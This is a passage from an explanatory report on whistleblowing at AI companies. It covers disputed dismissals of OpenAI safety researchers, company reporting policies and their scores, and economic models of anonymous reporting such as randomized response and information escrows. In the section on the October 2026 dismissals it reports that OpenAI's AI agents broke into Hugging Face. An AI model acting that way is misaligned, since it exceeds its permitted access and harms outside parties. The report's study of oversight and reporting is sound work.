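These complainants could stay anonymous more easily than people raising most other safety concerns, because their evidence was mostly standard agreements. Many employees had presumably seen the same agreements, so the company could not learn much about who had complained from the details in the complaint.

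### Two disputed dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team that Sutskever and Leike led, in the spring of 2024. According to Aschenbrenner, whose account the blogger thezvi discussed in *OpenAI #8*, he shared a memo with board members arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its technology. OpenAI later dismissed him for allegedly leaking a document about safety planning, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He says that he had removed the sensitive parts and that sharing documents this way was normal at the time. OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal.

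In the second dispute, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had objected to a risky product launch, a planned "adult mode", in the few weeks before, and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, but they do not claim to know why she lost her job. They argue that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation, and that her former coworkers will have noticed.

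### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were more focused on beating their competitors than on safety and were "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Anthropic did not immediately comment, although it had recently said it was taking action to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

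On 5 October, Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council alongside Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked Coxon to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were also listed to appear. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that former researchers warned the council that humanity might lose control of AI, and that the four companies could not quantify the worst-case risk.

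Menin also invited other current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", as Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. Menin has separately proposed a law that would give whistleblowers part of any fine an AI company pays for a violation they report.

Chen calls Coxon a whistleblower, but Coxon's posts warned about the direction of a whole industry and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule. Press reports of the resignation mention no retaliation. That is mildly encouraging, but Coxon had already left, and a company has little to gain from punishing a critic whose posts 100 million people have just read.

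### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety. Two of them had helped investigate the previous summer's hack, in which OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had let two outside organisations examine its internal records of the hack. One was METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Korbak was its technical contact.

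The three published a letter on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny working with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Each of them also describes what happened individually:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X. The letter adds that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while he was working on it.
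- **Balesni** had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models "monitorable", which means that people can follow a model's written reasoning and notice if it plans something harmful. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, by his account.
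- **Wang** says that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI first said that the safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a further statement that the findings came from "a thorough investigation". ABC News' *OpenAI fires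 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the fullest version of the company's case. OpenAI said that all three researchers had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations to give outside auditors a place inside the company, keep models monitorable, and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts. METR declined to comment.

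OpenAI's account is hard to assess because the company has not said publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled or when. It may have good reasons, such as employees' privacy or the possibility of a lawsuit. The researchers have given much more detail, but they are describing their own conduct and have an interest in how it looks. Both sides could be sincere. If OpenAI was still writing its rules on outside contact, Korbak could have believed he was following them while a manager believed he was not.

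*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) emphasizes the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September, Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. On 29 September, two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

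This sequence is awkward for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of a motive. On September 1, the news site The Information published an article, based on a leak, about security concerns over the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. A company might well investigate how its staff handled information after such an article, although OpenAI has not said that this happened. The three researchers deny being the source and say that the article undermined their own work.

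Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slowing down the most advanced AI development. This is evidence against the claim that the company dismissed everyone who voiced such concerns, since it would have lost hundreds of people. It could still have singled out a few who had unusual influence or close contact with outsiders.

The researchers say their dismissals have frightened former colleagues. Wang warned them on X that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss the three, an employee who cannot tell what they did wrong may avoid outside contact altogether.

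### Thirty whistleblowers in other industries

A few disputes at two companies cannot show how often retaliation happens. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a wider range of cases, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The 30 cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work. They recorded an answer as unknown when they were not confident of it.

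Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases. The figure is a range because 17 whistleblowers definitely suffered retaliation and three others may have, but information is missing. Harassment was the most common form (27% to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20% to 30%). At least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the person's career in roughly half of the cases and helped it in at least 17%.

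This retaliation rate is probably higher than the rate for whistleblowers in general. Journalists are more likely to cover a case if the employer behaved badly, and a report that a manager quietly acted on will rarely appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. The sample also contains only people whose reports eventually succeeded. Even without these biases, a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

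Only four of the 30 (13%) reported anonymously. Beri and Baker warn that this figure is unlikely to hold for whistleblowers generally, because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. They also suspect distress led some whistleblowers to overlook anonymity. Others may have wanted publicity, since retaliation is easier to see when the public knows who made the report. Kokotajlo's experience with his shares fits that explanation.

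Three of the four are now publicly known. Beri and Baker count Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who both leaked US government documents, as cases of broken anonymity. They do not count Thomas Tamm, a source for The New York Times whose name is also public, because he had told the reporters that they did not have to go to jail to protect him. Only the source of the Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore companies, remains unknown. Four cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and leaking state secrets invites a much more determined search than reporting an unfinished test would.

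The most important finding for a professional body may be the order in which people reported. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside it. Beri and Baker note that earlier research found the same shift from internal to external reporting in a sample without their bias towards famous cases. If AI employees behave similarly, many will approach an outside scheme only after complaining to a manager. The company will then already know who is unhappy and about what, so it may be able to work out who sent an anonymous report.

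At least 77% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied reported while they still worked for the organisation, whereas in the AI cases, Kokotajlo and Coxon issued their best-known warnings after resigning. If AI employees generally waited until they left, a reporting scheme would lose a lot of useful information, because a former employee cannot check whether the next test was also cut short.

### Where an untraceable channel could have helped

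An untraceable channel helps most when many people could have sent the report and nobody needs to know who did. Few of the AI cases meet both conditions.

| Case | Could an untraceable channel have helped? |
|---|---|
| SEC complaint about OpenAI's agreements | Yes. Many people had seen the same documents, and the complainants did use anonymity. |
| Alleged early release of GPT-4 in India | Probably. It was a specific event, and the staff who worked on the release may have been numerous. |
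| Right to Warn signatories still at OpenAI | Yes, for any specific concerns they had. The letter itself was a general appeal. |
| Kokotajlo | Only partly. He could have reported risks without his name, but would still have faced the exit agreement. |
| Aschenbrenner | Perhaps for the security memo, but not for the document he openly shared. |
| Safety executive | Probably not. The company already knew about her objections. |
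| Coxon | No. The warning was meant for the public and gained force from Coxon's name and career. |
| Korbak and Balesni | No. Their contact with outsiders was part of their work, and colleagues knew about it. |
| Wang | No. She reported opening the email herself. |

Employees known for a particular view may also be suspected of sending any anonymous report that reflects it. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had helped to start a position paper on monitoring models' reasoning. If OpenAI had received an anonymous report that a new model was becoming harder to monitor, it might have suspected them first because of their reputation, whoever had sent it and even if many other employees could have.

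Anonymous disclosures can endanger people who did not make them. The three researchers' letter describes rumours at OpenAI that connected them with a board-level memo, and they felt they had to deny leaking to The Information as well. A reporting scheme cannot stop a company from guessing wrongly who made a disclosure, but it might reduce the temptation to guess by waiting before passing on a concern and leaving out details that point to one team.

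Korbak and Balesni needed written rules on what they could tell an outside evaluator. In their letter, they ask OpenAI to publish such rules so that "no one has to guess" where the limits are. Under California law, a conversation with METR would not by itself be a protected disclosure, so an employee in Korbak's position depends heavily on the company's permission, which would be safer to have in writing.

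The evaluator with the unfinished test is in a better position than most of these people, having seen a specific event, not needing publicity, and perhaps never having criticised the company before. But far fewer people could have made the evaluator's report than had seen OpenAI's exit agreements, so the evaluator would be easier to identify. An evaluator who complained to a manager first may be the only plausible source.

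### Silence and motive

Nobody knows how many AI employees saw a problem and said nothing. Beri and Baker tried to learn about such employees by recording what they could find about the whistleblowers' colleagues, but the information was too sparse and imprecise to publish. At least 43% of the whistleblowers had to overcome a fear of retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Fear and doubt may well be more common among employees who stayed silent.

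Public cases leave out successful reports. If an employee tells a manager about an unfinished test and the manager reruns it, there is no dismissal, letter or news story. Public cases therefore make companies look more hostile than they are. They also leave out employees who stayed silent, which makes speaking up look more common than it is. The cases don't show how large either error is.

OpenAI's prominence in these cases is also hard to interpret. The company may treat critics worse than its competitors do, employ more people who are willing to speak publicly, or attract more attention from journalists. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many concerns employees raised at each company and what happened in each case.

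Most of the missing evidence about the dismissals is inside OpenAI. The most useful evidence would be how the company treated employees who mishandled information in the same way but had not raised safety concerns. The case for retaliation would be much stronger if they kept their jobs and much weaker if OpenAI dismissed them too. Emails from before the decision could also show when managers first considered dismissal and why. A court could order the company to produce these records, but employees deciding whether to report a problem have to judge the risk without them.

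## Surveys of AI workers and reviews of company reporting policies

Surveys can reach employees who saw a problem and said nothing. Nobody seems to have published a strong survey of staff at the leading AI companies. The evidence about the companies' written reporting policies is better, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs and other companies have answered questions about theirs.

### Surveys of AI workers

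Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half (54%) had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

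It is unclear how many people the agency asked, how it found them, or whether they worked at companies that build the most capable models. The agency also gains publicity from a dramatic result. Even with a good sample, 82% would not be the share of AI workers who hide safety problems, because it would also include an engineer who let a colleague exaggerate a product's accuracy or someone who kept quiet in the meeting but told a manager afterwards.

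The reasons people gave are more useful, though only suggestive. Lost equity and blacklisting may be common fears, and whistleblower law offers little help against either.

In a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI tools, three in ten employees felt unsafe telling their employer about harmful or unethical behaviour by AI tools because they feared retaliation, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. The respondents use AI at work, so their answers reveal little about the people who build it.

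AIWI has designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and disclosure channels. The core survey takes five minutes. Every question is optional, and respondents do not have to name their employer. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have released any results.

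AIWI needs to confirm that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are, and an anonymous reporting scheme would have the same problem. AIWI recruits in ways that give some assurance of where people work, asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and removes contradictory responses. It also monitors data on how people complete the survey, which is hard to reconcile with its promise to collect no metadata. People who volunteer for a whistleblowing charity's survey may be more worried than their colleagues, while the most frightened employees may not take part.

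AIWI has also interviewed current and former insiders. Its page *AI Companies*, which campaigns for companies to publish their policies, reports that a large share of these insiders did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One insider expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers were automatically notified when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no numbers for these interviews, so they can show that such fears exist but not how common they are.

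### The campaign for publishing policies

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, asking companies to publish their full reporting policies. Ideally, companies would also publish evidence of how well the policies work, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, and the share of reporters who later left the company. AIWI argues that employees cannot judge rules they have not seen, and that these policies contain no trade secrets. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

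OpenAI had already published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and Anthropic published one in December 2025. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*) that an AI company he declined to name had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

### OpenAI's policy

In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a 13-page version. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version was the most comprehensive policy of any frontier AI company.

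OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It divides reports into two kinds. "Misconduct" includes breaking the law and intentionally violating OpenAI's policies on AI safety. An "AI safety concern" is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework as one example.

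The unfinished test could fall under either heading. It sounds like misconduct if the evaluator reports that a colleague knowingly recorded the test as complete, but like a safety concern if the evaluator reports only that the testing fell short of the framework. The heading matters because OpenAI investigates misconduct, whereas its process for safety concerns is "not considered a formal investigation".

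OpenAI employees can report misconduct to a manager, to the compliance, legal, HR or security teams, or through the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports by voice or in writing. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions at work, but they can go to the compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. Contractors should first tell their own employer about misconduct that does not involve OpenAI employees, except in an emergency.

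The Integrity Line lets the compliance team exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify the sender. These protections would not help the evaluator much if only five people knew that the test had stopped early. AIWI also points out that only the policy's EU appendix requires the reporter's consent before OpenAI shares information that could reveal their identity.

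Under OpenAI's policy, staff can report to any government authority without telling the company, and the policy names the California attorney general's hotline. It does not clearly protect reports to professional bodies, which are not government authorities. It mentions protection for going to the press only in its EU appendix, and only in limited circumstances.

OpenAI handles a misconduct report in several steps:

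1. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a team, usually compliance, employee relations or security.
3. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with departments such as HR, then takes them to a manager to agree on the outcome and any discipline.
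5. OpenAI normally gives the reporter an update within 30 days of the report, and for some kinds of case may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing it.

That last check could easily miss a poor annual review or a smaller grant of shares several months later.

When someone reports a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a board committee. This could work well if executives wrongly believed that the test was complete. But if they knew it was unfinished and released the model anyway, the compliance team might conclude that the right people had made an informed decision, even though the framework required the full test.

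AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier policy and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight. OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received them. The remaining gaps include the lack of an appeal process and unclear independence from executives. The policy also omits the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, although OpenAI may provide them in practice.

### The other developers

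Anthropic's published policy is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers violations of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, while an unpublished policy covers other misconduct. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), anonymous reports under the original version went through an outside provider, NAVEX, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and any report about that officer went to the company's president. Anthropic also committed to monitoring the policy through internal and external reviews.

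Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that in 2026 it added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation. It made these changes to match version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, so an evaluator at Anthropic would need to check which version was in force when the test stopped.

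Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and on internal policies that outsiders cannot read. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that it acknowledges reports within seven days, reaches a final outcome within 90 days, and allows whistleblowers to go to regulators if it misses a deadline. These terms are better than OpenAI's, if the internal policies match the company's survey answers.

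Meta also keeps its main policy private, although it publishes a summary in its code of conduct. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a process for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of its AI safety framework. Employees could report anonymously, but every report would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, either of whom might have made the decision being reported.

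xAI offered much less in its late-2025 answers. Its policy covered violations of law but not of its own safety framework, set no deadlines, and allowed anonymous reports without specifying any technical protection for them. Earlier that year, the company had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept the policy private because it applied only to xAI employees.

Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba tells employees in its code of ethics to report violations to a compliance officer, and it forbids retaliation. The institute found no public reporting policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai, though either could have an internal one. None of the three has published a full safety framework, so their employees cannot hold them to public commitments of that kind.

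### How reviewers scored the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores reporting policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of the items from ISO 37002 (the international standard for whistleblowing systems), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and the EU Whistleblower Directive. The items form five groups: reporting channels, protection against retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. The overall score is the average of the five group scores.

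| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Not scored | Not scored | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For comparison, the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave ISO 37002 itself 8.35 in the July 2025 edition.

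An item scores zero if the institute has no information about it, so a company can raise its score just by answering questions. This probably explains much of Meta's rise in 2026, when it answered the survey after declining the year before. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited Google's openness about its policy as an example of progress. Yet AIWI notes that Google ranked in the bottom three in an evaluation of more than 70 companies' reporting systems in the Netherlands.

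Some of the scores look wrong. The Future of Life Institute (2025) gave OpenAI 10 for anonymous two-way reporting in November but 0 in July 2026, although the new policy describes such a channel. OpenAI's score for protecting reports to outside safety bodies and regulators also fell from 10 to 0, although its policy now names the California attorney general. Restoring both scores would raise OpenAI's total to about 6.1 and move it from third place to first. Another score may be too high, because the institute gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI found no commitment to one in the policy. These apparent errors make the small differences between the top three companies' scores unreliable.

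In July 2026, no company scored above zero for measuring how well its reporting system works, having the system independently certified, or monitoring for retaliation against whistleblowers for a year after an investigation.

Stelling and colleagues found a related weakness when they scored 12 companies' safety frameworks. Seven of the 12 received 0% for involving internal auditors, who could check a claim like the evaluator's without relying on the team that ran the test. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, so better oversight seems achievable.

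### The case for internal channels

OpenAI describes judging safety concerns as a "high context endeavor". A colleague who knows the system can open an evaluator's test log, see what is missing and perhaps rerun the test before the model's release. An outside body would first have to understand the test and get evidence it has no power to demand. OpenAI also says internal reports help it understand problems early and learn from them.

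Companies also worry about confidentiality. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets. It forbids the latter except in legally protected disclosures, citing the importance of its technology to US national security. According to The Information, several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets might get out, although Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

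These are good reasons to have an internal channel, and most reporters would probably try one first anyway. They do less to justify relying on it alone, because the company accused of the violation runs the investigation. OpenAI told the institute that its investigators can examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval, but they still work for OpenAI, and a manager helps decide the outcome in misconduct cases. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's.

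The colleagues who best understand a report are also the most likely to recognise who wrote it. A professional body may not need much confidential information to find out whether other companies have the same problem. It could ask them whether their test forms have a box for "incomplete" without knowing anything about the model or the results. It would need more detail to check that the report was true.

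### Policy and practice

Employees who rely only on a company's written promise not to retaliate may be unable to enforce it in court. AIWI warns that internal policies do not usually create legal rights without explicit wording to that effect, and most US technology workers have contracts that allow dismissal without a reason.

Companies can also discourage critics without breaking their reporting policies. Meta's policy scored 4.7, but the company has used a non-disparagement agreement, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach, to stop a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir. The institute assesses such conduct separately and believes it undermines Meta's policy score. OpenAI's policy forbade retaliation when the company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, but that does not establish whether the dismissals were retaliation.

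Figures on how often staff use a reporting channel would be hard to interpret on their own. If an AI company received only two reports in a year, its staff might have seen few problems, raised most of them with their managers, or been too afraid to use the channel. An anonymous staff survey could help distinguish between these explanations. The institute suggests a benchmark of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

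## Economic models of anonymous reporting

Economists have studied how fear keeps staff from reporting problems and how an investigator might overcome it. Their models treat the reporter, the employer and the investigator as players in a game, each choosing what serves them best given what the others are likely to do. One surprising result is that an investigator who acts on every report may receive none.

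### Why acting on every report can silence reporters

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a game between an agent who may misbehave, a monitor who can report the misbehavior, and a principal who decides whether to intervene. In the unfinished-test example, these could be the manager who ordered the shortcut, the evaluator, and a regulator. The regulator cannot verify the report. The manager can see whether an investigation begins and can credibly threaten to punish the evaluator if one does.

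The simplest policy is to investigate whenever a report arrives and never otherwise. It fails in four steps:

1. An investigation proves that someone reported, because nothing else could have started it.
2. The manager threatens to punish the evaluator if an investigation begins.
3. The evaluator expects the punishment and stays silent.
4. No investigation begins, so the manager never has to carry out the threat and it costs nothing.

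Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal, here the regulator, who is too responsive to reports will stop receiving them. The regulator may then take the silence to mean that the team is following the standard. The remedy is to make investigations depend less on reports.

To take made-up figures, suppose the regulator investigates 60% of the teams that someone reports and 30% of the teams that nobody reports. Silence no longer keeps the evaluator safe, because an investigation may begin anyway. If dismissal would cost the evaluator $500,000, reporting adds $500,000 to their expected loss under the simple policy but only $150,000 under the mixed one. An evaluator whose conscience makes speaking up worth $300,000 would report only under the mixed policy. (One who cares only about getting the test rerun has less to gain from it, because the report also has less effect.)

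The mixed policy makes the threat expensive for the manager. To keep it credible, the manager has to punish the evaluator in the 30% of cases where an investigation begins even though the evaluator stayed silent. Dismissing a skilled employee costs money and may lead to a lawsuit. The manager also learns less from an investigation. If the manager initially saw a 10% chance that the evaluator had reported, an investigation raises that estimate to 100% under the simple policy but only to 18% under the mixed one.

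The drawback is that the regulator ignores 40% of reports, which is hard to accept if a company is about to release a dangerous model. A regulator with more staff could investigate every reported team and half of the others. The manager's suspicion would still rise only to 18%, because it depends on the ratio of the two investigation rates. Routine audits would provide similar cover, so California's lawmakers may have removed some protection for reporters when they removed independent audits from SB 53.

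The model has only one monitor. If five people knew about the unfinished test, the manager would have to guess who reported it or punish all five. Either would make the threat more burdensome to carry out, but could also hurt people who said nothing.

### Garbled answers

Garbling adds random false answers to the reports at a known rate, so that no single recorded answer proves what a person said. The idea dates from 1965, when Warner's *Randomized Response* proposed a way to survey people about things they would rather hide. Each person spins a spinner that the interviewer cannot see. It points to group A with a known probability and otherwise to group B, and the person says only whether it points to their own group. The interviewer cannot tell which group a "yes" refers to, but can estimate the size of each group from the total number of yeses.

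DRZE's *Randomized response*, a page from a German bioethics centre, describes a simpler version used in a survey of doping. Participants whose mothers were born between January and April had to answer yes, whether or not it was true. The researchers did not know the mothers' birthdays, but they knew what share of people are born in those months.

A professional body could use the same method to ask AI staff whether their team had recorded an unfinished safety test as complete in the past year. Suppose 300 people answer honestly, the true rate is 10%, and a computer records each "no" as "yes" with a probability of 20%. On average, 30 people say yes, and the computer changes 54 of the 270 noes to yeses. The records then contain 84 yeses, or 28%.

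To recover the true rate, the professional body subtracts the 20% of false yeses that it would expect if everyone said no, and divides by the remaining 80%:

(0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.10

The standard error, which is how much the estimate would typically vary by chance, is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 300) / 0.80, or about 3.2 percentage points. The professional body could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was between 4% and 16%. But only 30 of the 84 recorded yeses are true, so if a manager saw a yes on one person's record, there would be only a 36% chance that the person had really said yes.

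Garbling makes the estimate less precise. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be only 1.7 points, and a garbled survey would need 1,050 people to match it. Warner gives a similar example in which the sample has to grow from about 100 people to 400.

Garbling is worth the added noise only if enough people would otherwise lie. Warner calculated the trade-off for a survey of 1,000 people in which 60% belong to group A and a tenth of those deny it when asked directly. A spinner that pointed to A 70% of the time reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, by 60%. A spinner that pointed to A 60% of the time increased it by 62%, because the added noise caused more error than the lies would have. These calculations assume that everyone tells the truth when using the spinner. Warner called that an empirical question, and a field trial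 of garbling has since examined it.

Garbling protects people poorly in small groups. If the evaluator is the only one of the five to say yes, there is a 41% chance that the computer changes none of the four colleagues' answers, leaving the evaluator's as the only recorded yes. A recorded no also proves that a colleague didn't say yes, since the computer never changes a yes. Warner's spinner avoids this second problem because people in either group can give either answer. It also doesn't require anyone to trust a computer with their real answer.

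A garbled survey suits a learning channel better than an enforcement channel. It could show that unfinished tests are common enough to justify changing a standard, but not which test someone needs to rerun. Investigating all 84 teams with a recorded yes would include 54 teams whose yes came from a random number. In the intimidation model, those 54 investigations are useful because they stop managers from treating an investigation as proof of a report. The teams might still find them unfair, especially if penalties could follow.

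### Randomness in the choice of audits

When an auditor uses reports about several companies to decide which to audit next, the choice may reveal that somebody reported. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, point out that this is a particular problem for AI, where a developer might connect the timing of a safety audit with one employee. They propose a guarantee based on differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a published result can reveal about any one record. Under this guarantee, adding or removing one report changes the probability of any pattern of audits by at most a chosen amount, δ. If δ is 0.1, a company that starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether a particular report exists can raise that chance to at most 55% by studying the audits.

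The traditional approach adapts Warner's method by auditing the most-reported company some of the time and a random company the rest of the time. Richter and Kusner prove that this hardly works. With ten companies, an auditor who chose at random would miss the most-reported company 90% of the time. With δ at 0.1, the traditional approach would still miss it at least 80% of the time.

In one model, adding random noise to the number of reports about each company and auditing the company with the highest noisy total gives better results than the traditional approach. The audited company's count then resets to zero. Unlike in the traditional approach, a large difference in reports can outweigh the noise. For a single choice between two companies with δ at 0.1, the model's formula implies that the auditor picks the more-reported company 57% of the time if it leads by one report and 96% if it leads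 by ten.

An AI reporting scheme might rarely see a lead of ten reports. With a lead of one, the auditor does little better than chance, and a cleverer method could not do much better. If one report could reliably trigger an audit, the audit would be strong evidence that the report was made, so a scheme cannot promise a lone reporter both strong deniability and a strong response. Reporters who file several reports about the same problem also weaken their own protection, because each report raises the limit on what the audits can reveal about them.

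Richter and Kusner tested their method only in simulations because they could not obtain data from real audits. They assume that the auditor keeps the reports secret, and they warn that the guarantee does not cover leaked access logs or overly narrow audits. Choosing the company partly at random will not help much if the auditors then ask only about the evaluator's test.

### Information escrow

An information escrow is meant to ensure that nobody has to accuse someone alone. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose that people deposit allegations with a trusted intermediary, who forwards them only after receiving a set number against the same person. Their main example is sexual harassment at universities, but they also recommend escrows for whistleblowing.

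People may hesitate to be the first to report a violation because a lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish, and because they may be unsure that what happened was wrong. Both problems seem likely at an AI company, particularly if its safety framework often uses vague phrases like "as appropriate". An escrow holds each allegation until it can be forwarded with another, so people can report without knowing whether anyone else has come forward and still be sure that their allegation won't be forwarded alone. Keeping the allegations secret also makes it harder to copy an earlier one.

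Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where each harasser has between one and four victims. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow, an intermediary that holds allegations and forwards them once there are two against the same professor. They also assumed that if there were an escrow, 5% of the victims who would otherwise complain directly would use it instead, as would 15% of those who would otherwise stay silent.

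In Ayres and Unkovic's model, the escrow raised a harasser's average chance of facing an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, and about 74% of deposits were never matched. These figures are only illustrative, because they chose the inputs after informally asking professors and students what seemed plausible.

The escrow can also do harm, because it tempts people who would have complained directly to wait for a match:

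- For a harasser with only one victim, the chance of an investigation fell from 10% to 9.5%.
- When 70% of victims would have complained directly, the average chance fell from 94.6% to 93.8%.
- When 10% would have complained directly, the escrow reduced investigations once about 30% of those people switched to it.
- When release required three allegations instead of two, 97.1% of deposits went unmatched.

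An escrow therefore works best where few people would report directly and the same wrongdoer acts repeatedly. The first condition may well hold at AI companies, but the second is less certain because a team might cut a test short only once. About 14% of victims in the simulation made a deposit. If the evaluator's four colleagues did so at the same rate, there would be a 55% chance that none of them made a deposit and the evaluator's report stayed in escrow. Meanwhile, the company could release the model. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors complain directly at any time, which seems essential for urgent dangers.

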